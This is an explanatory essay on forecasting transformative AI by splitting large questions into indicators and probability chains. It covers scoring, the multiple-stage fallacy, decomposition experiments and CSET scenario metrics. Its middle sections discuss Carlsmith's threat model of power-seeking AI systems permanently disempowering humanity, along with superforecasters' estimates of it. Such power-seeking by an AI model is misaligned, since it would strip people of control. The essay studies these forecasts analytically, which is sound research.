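# Breaking forecasts about transformative AI into observable indicators

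## Why large questions about AI are broken into smaller ones

Judgmental forecasting means asking people for probabilities of future events and later comparing them with what happened. Intelligence agencies, research institutes and hobbyists use it to forecast elections, wars, epidemics and prices. It works best on questions that can be resolved within months. People most want to know whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, or whether it will change the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, but those questions take decades to resolve. AI that causes a change on that scale is called transformative AI. Some forecasting groups therefore break the large question, called the target question, into smaller ones about things they can observe sooner. This is called decomposition, and the things they observe are called indicators.

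### A question that nobody can score yet

"Will AI transform the economy by 2040?" is a typical target question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asks a similar question of LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Panelists estimate where AI's impact by 2040 will fall on a scale of technological importance. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. On average, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. The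 superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, or roughly a two in three chance.

Both groups had moved towards the higher levels since they first answered, nine months before. Nobody can say yet whether they moved closer to the truth. Surveys of AI researchers leave the same doubt. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the median date for artificial general intelligence went from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or repeating an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years ahead. (The 2061 figure does not fit the habit, since it lay more than forty years off, which speaks a little for the first reading.)

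Part of the trouble with large questions is their vague wording. One person may take "transform" to mean economic growth of 15% a year and another the loss of half of all office jobs, and in 2040 both could claim to have been right. Vague wording also makes it harder to prove a forecaster wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster who seems to be wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or still will.

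Forecasters guard against this with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide what counts as a yes or a no when a question closes. One tournament question asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, and the criteria defined "significant" as 20 or more infected people and five casualties (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a common check on such rules called the clairvoyance test, under which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The 2040 question fails this test because a clairvoyant would have to ask what "transform" means. Defining it as growth in world output above a set threshold would fix this, but AI could conceivably remake work, medicine and government while growth stayed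 below that threshold.

Even a perfectly worded question about 2040 is hard to answer because the date is so far off. How quickly accuracy falls with distance is disputed. Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that on events three to five years away, the best forecasters become increasingly hard to tell from people guessing at random. Tetlock's later work is less bleak. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, some of them 25 years ahead. They also noted that Tetlock's earlier studies had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond five years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster. However, the samples were small, and the researchers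 deliberately picked slow-moving variables to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. AI is not slow-moving, so the result is only modestly encouraging for AI forecasts.

People also make arithmetic mistakes when forecasting over long periods. If an event has the same chance *f* in every year, independently of the other years, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A yearly chance of 5% therefore becomes about 51% over the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040. People can get this wrong by adding up the yearly chances, which gives 70%, or by using the yearly 5% for the whole period. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast such risks accumulate.

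The long wait for large questions to resolve probably does most harm to forecasters' own development. A panel that answered only questions about 2040 would get its first score in 2040. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, questions stayed open for 109 days on average. After 25 of the 199 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years. Organisers can therefore find skilled forecasters early, and those forecasters can learn from the new scores they get each time a question closes. Atanasov (2023) cites evidence that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more to its accuracy than the method used to collect or combine their answers.

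### What a score measures

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes questions with resolution criteria, collects probabilities from its users, lets them revise their forecasts as news comes in, and scores them once the answer is known. A panel such as LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly to track how individuals change their minds. Both usually combine many answers into a single number, called an aggregate forecast, such as the median.

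The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

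Different studies may score forecasts on different scales. Mellers and colleagues add the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question, so the 70% forecast scores 0.18. On their scale, which runs from 0 to 2, participants averaged 0.30. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events to prepare for. Suppose that 20 out of 100 possible events happen. One forecaster knows the base rate, meaning how often events of this sort have happened in the past, and answers 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16.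 A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which four happen. He is equally well calibrated, but he scores 0.07 because he can separate events that will happen from events that will not, an ability forecasting researchers call discrimination.

One question is not enough to judge either quality. When 2040 comes, everyone who said 70% will score either 0.09 or 0.49, but it takes scores on many questions to tell whether 70% was a sensible number.

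Good forecasters start with base rates, though these can be uninformative alone. Scoblic and Tetlock say the best forecasters break a question into parts, look up how often similar things have happened, adjust for whatever is peculiar about the case, and keep revising. Similar cases are hard to find for AI's effect on the economy, because few technologies have been on the scale of electricity, and people disagree about which of them AI resembles. Smaller questions are easier because forecasters can start from past data on company investment, the share of firms using AI, and scores on standard tests.

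### From tournaments to clusters of questions

The method grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2005 he published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on world affairs. The experts had trouble beating simple statistical models. They were also overconfident, since events they called certain happened only 80% of the time. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a contest among five research groups to forecast the answers to more than 200 questions about politics and economics.

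Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that its best way of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. The project trained its volunteers in probability, put many of them in teams, and each year moved the top 2%, the original superforecasters, into their own elite teams. Their scores did not sink back towards the average, although some experts had expected their luck to run out.

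Accurate answers to short-term questions still left officials without much of what they wanted to know. Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that good forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but an official wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades. Scenario planning, which goes back to nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, covers decades but produces stories without probabilities. RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050 ran from triumph to implosion, and it is hard to write a strategy that suits all of them.

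Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. For each scenario, analysts would write a cluster of near-term questions whose answers help show which future is arriving. The cluster for a triumphant China asked whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. One answer should not settle the matter, but if the forecasts on all the questions move in the same direction, a government has reason to reconsider its strategy before the events take place.

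They also saw clusters of questions as a defence against bias. People who have imagined a scenario tend to find signs of it everywhere, and people are poor judges of which events of their own time will turn out to matter. Fixed criteria and a varied set of questions make both errors less likely. But someone still has to choose the questions, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that when informed observers rely on hunches to do so, there is no objective assurance that they chose well.

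In an early example, Tetlock's slides for *How much better can we get* grouped smaller questions around the question of whether AI would drive a "4th industrial revolution". These included whether half of all accounting jobs would be automated by 2020, whether the robotics industry would be worth more than $155 billion that year, whether driverless Uber cars would operate in Las Vegas in 2017, and whether the Go program AlphaGo would beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Karger and colleagues explain how experts nominated such indicators in 2015. Each was meant to correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other indicators. By the end of 2020, AlphaGo had won its match, but accountants had largely kept their jobs. An observer therefore had a striking positive result on AI's abilities and a clear negative one on its effect on work, with no rule for weighing them against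 each other.

### Four steps

Forecasters have since turned the idea into a procedure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes one version, developed partly on Foretell, a public forecasting site inspired by Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal. Applied to the 2040 question, this version has four steps.

1. Split the question. Analysts list the drivers of the outcome, which here might be the abilities of AI systems, the speed at which firms adopt them, the supply of computing power, and regulation.
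2. Choose indicators. For each driver they look for a measurable quantity or event, and write a question about it with resolution criteria and a closing date. Ideally they prefer questions whose answers would change the target forecast most, a property that researchers measure as value of information.
3. Combine forecasts. Many people answer each question, and the organisers compute an aggregate.
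4. Carry the result back. Analysts work out what the aggregates, and later the actual outcomes, imply for the target question. The RAND group calls this recomposition, and its product may be a dashboard, a written report or an index.

The last step is the least mechanical, since the RAND group relies on managers, data analysts and subject experts to judge how the separate forecasts interact. It also takes separate evidence to show that the indicators are informative, that people forecast them accurately, and that learning their outcomes improves the long-run forecast. A panel could forecast next year's sales of AI chips very well even if chip sales have no bearing on the economy of 2040. If chip sales do matter, panelists may still revise their 2040 forecasts badly, or fail to revise them, once the sales figures come out.

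### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

Choosing indicators involves what Karger and colleagues call the trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question that resolves soon and cleanly often has doubtful relevance to the long run, while an obviously relevant one may take decades to resolve. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Russell and Norvig, in their 1995 AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Most other AI forecasters had tried to predict machine intelligence in general, for which Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no measure of progress, and most of those forecasts had done poorly. But people would have learned very little about jobs or growth from the chess forecast.

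Karger and colleagues recommend combining questions whose answers anyone can check, but whose link to long-run outcomes is shaky, with questions that plainly matter but may never resolve clearly. For the второй type, they suggest reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer and receive a score within days. The score measures agreement among good forecasters, who they admit can share a misconception. They argue that the effort would be worthwhile even if it improved foresight only one to five years ahead. In that case, most of a decade would remain uncovered for a question about 2040, and someone would have to judge how much the near-term answers indicate about those later years.

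## Chains of conditions and their effect on accuracy

To cover the years that near-term answers do not reach, some forecasters use a chain, which is a list of everything that has to happen before the target event can. They give each step a probability on the supposition that all the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply. For three steps A, B and C the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

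where the bar means "given". Longer chains add more terms in the same way. The rule is a theorem of probability, so people who argue about chains are arguing about which steps belong on the list and which numbers to put in.

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of conditions makes small disagreements large. If one forecaster assigns 0.8 to each of six steps and another assigns 0.7, their final estimates are about 0.26 and 0.12. They might hardly notice a difference of 0.1 on any one step, but the first estimate is more than twice the second.

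It also matters whether forecasters really suppose that the earlier steps have happened. Take two events that each have a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.25. But if the second has a probability of 0.8 once the first has happened, the chance of both is 0.40. (Think of two neighbouring countries that tend to copy each other's laws.)

The gap widens in longer chains, because each success is evidence about the next one. Suppose that six steps all depend on whether AI research keeps up its pace, and that there is a 50% chance it will. Each step has a 95% chance if it does and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each step therefore has a 70% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.45⁶, which is 37%. A forecaster who conditioned each step on the earlier successes would give 70% to the first step, 79% to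 the second and 94% to the sixth, since five successes in a row would make it nearly certain that research had kept up its pace.

Few people can do this in their heads, and popular advice may not help. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* tells readers to split a big question into parts, estimate each part "independently" and combine the estimates. If "independently" means without regard to the other answers, following this advice will give 12% instead of the correct 37%.

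### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of conditions to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. His premises are about what he calls APS systems. These are advanced, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; planning, meaning they make and carry out plans; and strategically aware, meaning they understand what they could do with power over people.

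Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, later had superforecasters go through the same premises, under a $231,000 Open Philanthropy contract with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's forecasts on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

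| By 2070, given the premises above | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
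| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he put low and high values on the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

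The two columns show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed, which a comparison of their final estimates would have hidden. The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and together gave them 42% against his 21%. But they thought catastrophe was much less likely to follow. If the first three premises are true, their numbers give a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, while his give 25%. Part of this difference is ethical, since Carlsmith points out that the sixth premise has a lot to do with philosophy. However, replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with his 95% raises the product of all their estimates only to 0.5%.

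The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability of all six premises together at 1%, about five times the 0.2% given by multiplying their medians. Part of the gap may arise because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. The superforecasters may also not have fully assumed that the earlier premises were true when they judged the later ones. Good Judgment's organisers knew of this danger and added a survey question asking whether each forecaster's product differed from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, but estimates that can change fivefold with the choice of method are a poor basis for precise claims about small risks.

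Their other answers imply a still higher probability. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, though this figure is for a broader event and allows 130 more years for it to happen.

### Ten steps to 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by that year between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must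 be in large-scale use by 2043, and called it transformative AGI. This is a much stricter standard than change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job would not meet it.

The first five steps are technical. People have to invent the algorithms (60%), find a way for the systems to learn faster than humans do (40%), bring the cost of doing one person's work below $25 an hour (16%), produce cheap and capable robots (60%), and expand the production of chips and electricity enormously (46%). These probabilities multiply to about 1%. The other five steps are avoiding delays from regulation (70%), from AI itself, for example if an early AGI warned people to slow down (90%), from war (70%), from pandemics (90%) and from economic depression (95%).

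Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low number. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%. It would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for the product to reach 50%. Changing one estimate therefore makes little difference. Tripling the lowest, from 16% to about 50%, would raise the product only from about 0.4% to 1.2%.

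They say they checked for missing routes and poor conditioning. Their steps do not depend on a particular algorithm, but they do require transformative AGI to run on transistor chips made in expensive factories. They also changed many of their numbers to fit a world on its way to AGI. Conditioning on such a world raises the estimate in some ways, because they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and lowers it in others, because they also expect more war and regulation.

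It is less clear that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders went far enough. By the third step, the algorithms and very fast learning already exist, and such systems might greatly speed up work on chips and robots. They considered this but were pessimistic, mainly because the physics of semiconductors limits energy efficiency. Anyone who disagrees on that point should raise several of the ten probabilities at once, which can increase the product a good deal.

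### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of long chains the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes his account of it and replies. Yudkowsky describes three faults:

- People multiply probabilities that they have not conditioned on the earlier steps. Even those who try to do so adjust too little, because imagining a success changes their minds less than seeing one.
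- They leave out other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional steps as required.
- They prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so anyone who lists enough steps can drive the total towards zero. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six "stages of doom". Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver judged the later stages, he still had in mind the candidate he knew at the outset, not one who had just won months of contests. The third fault does harm even when each number looks generous, since twenty-four steps at 95% each give a combined probability of only 29%.

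Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death so that someone may revive them later) would work. Kaufman agreed that all three faults are real, but said he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones and knew of no other route likely enough to matter. In his first version, the categories of "other" failures had added up to 75%, which he later corrected. In defence of the chain, he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying through the stages of a sale, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the total. However, a business can measure every stage and check the total soon afterwards, while nobody can do either for AGI in 2043.

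Replacing the chain with a short argument or a direct forecast can also mislead. Carlsmith notes that either can hide how many things have to go right, and that some events really do require many. He tested his own estimate by compressing the six premises into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had deliberately made the versions agree.

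### Splitting an event into alternatives

People can also split an event into the different ways it could happen and add the probabilities, which tends to raise the total. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this effect in 1994 with support theory, according to which people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, and a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22% and from some other natural cause at 33%, a total of 73%. Other participants, who judged natural causes as a whole, said 58%. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the higher total was more accurate here, but splitting can also inflate an estimate that was already right.

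*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a forecaster who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many alternatives can end up with a total that is far too high, even though each estimate looks reasonable. The post adds that people rarely add up the probabilities and are more likely to say that the case for something "is disjunctive", which leaves the listener with a vague sense that it must be likely.

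A chain of six steps to catastrophe is also a list of six points where the world could escape it. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 35% chance of escape at the first premise, 13% at the second and 31% at the third, and about 95% over all six. If people overestimate the chance of each escape once they see it written down, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe will be too low. Critics of his report objected that he had the structure backwards, because survival needs many things to go right. Forecasters who started from the critics' list of conditions for survival might well get a much higher risk from the same beliefs. It is sensible to write the question both ways and see how far the answers differ.

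### Experiments on accuracy

Finding out whether splitting a question makes answers more accurate requires a test, because arguments about bias cannot settle it. People have to answer the same question whole and in parts, and the right answer has to be known so that both results can be checked against it.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five quantities to estimate. Half the students estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, and the researchers did the arithmetic. One question was how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969 (the answer is 1.8 billion). For this question, the second group estimated parts such as the population, the share of people who smoked cigarettes, pipes or cigars or chewed tobacco, how much each of them used, and how many cigarettes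 go into a pound. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so 1 is perfect and 10 means ten times too high or too low.

Over three groups of students they made 13 comparisons. The split version was significantly more accurate in nine and slightly worse in one. The gains were largest where the students knew least:

- For the number of American families, splitting made almost no difference. The median error in the second group was 1.3 either way.
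- For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the split ones.
- For the number of postcards that Philadelphia students had sent in to win a rock concert, splitting reduced the median error in the second group from 831 to 148. That is a big improvement, but the estimates were still useless.

Some of the gain may have come from extra thought, since the students with the split version had many more questions to answer. The researchers told the third group to use the full 15 minutes whichever version they had. In that group, the median error on the tobacco question was 9 for direct estimates and 5.7 for split ones. The advantage of splitting was smaller than in the first two groups, where the direct estimates had median errors of 103 and 18. The researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions for the third group, so the comparison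 with the first two groups is rough. AI forecasters usually have to split questions themselves, and in a side test, 11 students who did this for two of the problems did a little worse than 11 who received a ready-made split, though the difference was not significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later narrowed the claim in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting had helped on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems, and splitting again helped with the extreme and uncertain ones. MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, draws on these results to advise forecasters to split a quantity only when they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also recommends getting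 several people's estimates and, where possible, trying several splits and reconciling the results.

The review also warns that multiplication is very sensitive to errors in the same direction. If someone overestimates each of three parts by a factor of two, the product is eight times too high. If they instead underestimate one of the three by the same factor, the product is only twice too high. Someone optimistic about AI may be too optimistic at every step, in which case the errors will not cancel.

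All these experiments were about quantities, whereas a chain like Carlsmith's multiplies the probabilities of events. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a critical review published online, emphasizes this difference. It relies on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years and only a few studies that compared split forecasts with whole ones. Most of these dealt with time series, for example by having people estimate a series' trend and seasonal swings separately. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a warning that splitting a forecast can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complicated or less familiar than the whole, or if people tire of answering many questions.

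The review proposes a quick test for chains of yes/no events. Four forecasters, spending 20 minutes on each question and splitting a random selection of the questions into steps, could together make 70 forecasts in under six hours. One reader commented that any gain might come just from the extra thinking that splitting requires. The test would partly address this concern by allowing the same 20 minutes for every question, whether or not it is split.

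Language models have made larger tests possible. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 random questions from a set of 1,499 about politics, economics, court cases and other news, all of which closed by the end of 2025. For each, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question twice, once with only the ordinary research and once with the subquestions, their forecasts and the extra research added. It read the added material and gave a probability, without multiplying any of the forecasts together.

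With subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The 95% intervals were 0.122 to 0.161 without subquestions and 0.115 to 0.149 with them. They overlap widely, but that alone is weak evidence against a difference because both versions answered the same questions. Bosse and colleagues also redrew their sample at random 10,000 times, and the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the draws. They call the improvement significant in their abstract, but 94.4% is just short of the usual 95% standard, even on a one-sided test.

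The improvement came entirely from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Discrimination got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra material may have improved calibration by lowering forecasts that had been too high. On the full set, the models' forecasts averaged between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened.

Bosse and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether more research effort improves forecasts, so they did not compare the subquestions with an equal amount of ordinary research. The subquestion research also took place two days later than the rest, so it may have included some newer information. A control in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) suggests that effort alone can improve accuracy a good deal. The paper's method gives a model a cluster of related questions. When the researchers replaced these with ten independent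 runs of the same question, the Brier score still improved, from 0.152 for the original forecasts to 0.138. The two experiments used different questions, so their gains are not directly comparable. But before crediting subquestions with the 0.009 gain, one would need to rule out that asking the same question several times would have helped as much.

### From tobacco to transformative AI

The old experiments apply best to large, unfamiliar quantities, which are common in AI forecasting. The cost step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain involves one. They reached their 16% by combining an estimate of how much computing AGI would need, using the human brain as a guide, with an estimate of how far hardware would improve. But the students knew roughly how many people lived in the United States and how much smokers smoke, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how much computing AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer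 and Sanders put 80% probability on a range from a ten-thousandth to ten thousand times the brain's computing. MacGregor's condition, that people know the parts better than the whole, is hard to meet when one part is that uncertain.

It is harder still for conditional events in a world that nobody has seen. To judge Carlsmith's third premise, people must compare the difficulty of building two kinds of system that do not exist yet, and Carlsmith himself found part of the comparison hard to think about. Forecasters may find it easier to say how worried they are about AI overall, in which case Lawrence and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar parts would apply. No experiment described here compared the accuracy of a chain of conditional probabilities with that of a direct forecast, so the accuracy of such chains is largely unknown even for next year's events.

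The test by Bosse and colleagues offers modest support for a looser use of smaller questions, in which the forecaster treats the answers as evidence without multiplying probabilities. Conditional trees are closer to this use, since they give a probability for the target question under each answer to an indicator question. But the questions in the test closed within about ten weeks. A little more searching can help with such questions, for example by turning up a court date or a draft law, but it cannot help as much with a question about 2070.

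Forecasters can learn something from a chain before it is complete if its early steps resolve first. If Carlsmith's first premise came true, his 5% would rise to about 8%, provided that his later numbers already took this into account. If the first three came true, it would rise to 25%, while the superforecasters' product would rise only to 0.5%. Most of their disagreement is about the later premises, so it could last until very late. Carlsmith also says that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Even the first would need a rule for deciding when an AI system counts as strategically aware.

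## From scenarios to measurable quantities

Forecasters can also leave the large question loosely worded and define the indicators precisely, then weigh the answers together instead of multiplying probabilities. In a chain of conditions, a single step with a 1% probability limits the final probability to 1% or less. When forecasters weigh indicators together, one unfavourable answer counts against the outcome, but other answers can outweigh it. No theorem determines how much each answer should count, so forecasters have to decide.

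### Three versions of 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried this approach on Foretell, which it launched in June 2020. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) distinguishes scenarios, predictors and metrics. A scenario describes a possible state of the world three to seven years ahead. A predictor is a trend that should appear earlier if the scenario is going to happen, such as growing tension between the United States and China. A metric is something forecasters can check within three to 18 months, such as the value of trade between the two countries. CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor because no single one captures it fully.

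CSET built its scenarios from two uncertainties: whether US-China tensions would rise or fall, and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described three of the four combinations:

- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines. The world economy has not recovered from the pandemic, and defence money replaces private money for speculative AI research.
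- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and the industry booms. Technology companies hire remote workers all over the world.
- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry booms. The industry wants foreign talent and free trade, and clashes with the defence establishment over both.

The scenarios leave out a fourth world, with falling tensions and a declining AI industry, partly because AI would matter less to security there. CSET's later brief adds that experts thought this world unlikely. Leaving it out was a reasonable simplification, but it meant that no forecast on the site could count as evidence for it.

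The brief *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains why officials would want to know which scenario was becoming more likely. A policy that works in all three scenarios is safest, but hedging has drawbacks and becomes less worthwhile as one scenario becomes more probable.

Aiken and Page listed seven predictors of the Domestic & Securitized scenario: more US-China tension, more defence spending on AI research, less commercial spending on it, less migration of skilled workers, no growth in remote technology work, less open research, and supply chains that are less international. Under tension alone, they listed trade, bans on particular companies, a trade truce, visas for Chinese nationals, territorial conflicts and public opinion. By October 2020, Page and colleagues had crowd forecasts for 11 metrics under five of the seven predictors.

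### Measuring surprise

Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. They saw each metric's past values and forecast its future ones. CSET also extended the past values with exponential smoothing, a statistical method that projects a series forward and gives recent values the most weight. It then compared the two:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% interval

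For trade between the United States and China in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 in the direction of less trade. Dividing the gap by the interval's width puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale, and gives a change of a given size more weight in a series that is usually steady. In 2019, actual trade fell $109 billion short of its projection. This gap was smaller than the one forecast for 2021, but the departure was larger, at 1.5, because the interval was only $71 billion wide.

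The comparison also shows that trend departure shrinks as a change persists, because the projection absorbs the change. The interval for 2021, for example, was wider because it included the unusual figure for 2019. Two countries that had settled into hostility might therefore show no departure at all. Page and colleagues wanted a measure of surprise to show analysts when to rethink their assumptions. But a scenario can also come about because old trends continue, and trend departure would give analysts no warning of that.

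The table gives the October 2020 results. "For" means that the trend in the first column is a sign of the scenario, and "against" means that the opposite trend is a sign of it. O visas are for people of extraordinary ability, and H-1B visas are for skilled workers.

| Predictor | Departures of its metrics | Average | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
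| More US-China tension | Less trade 0.9; fewer Chinese O visas 1.1; worse US opinion of China 0.5; more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0 | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| More defence spending on AI research | Contracts 0.4; grants 0 | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| More commercial spending on AI research | Big technology firms' revenue 0.3; private fundraising 0.3; machine-learning job adverts 0 | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
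| More skilled migration | H-1B visas at big technology firms −0.3 | −0.3 | Against | For | Not used |
| More remote technology work | Remote software jobs 5.2 | 5.2 | Against | For | Not used |

Page and colleagues judged that Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance fit the evidence about equally well. Tension and defence spending were both evidence against Virtually Integrated, while commercial spending was weak evidence for Tense Economic-Security Balance over Domestic & Securitized.

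The averages depend on how the metrics are weighted. With equal weights, the tension predictor comes to 0.6. Page and colleagues showed that giving trade 50%, the airspace incursions 10% and the other two metrics 20% each would raise it to 0.8. They did not combine the predictors into one score per scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors in choosing and weighting the parts without adding insight.

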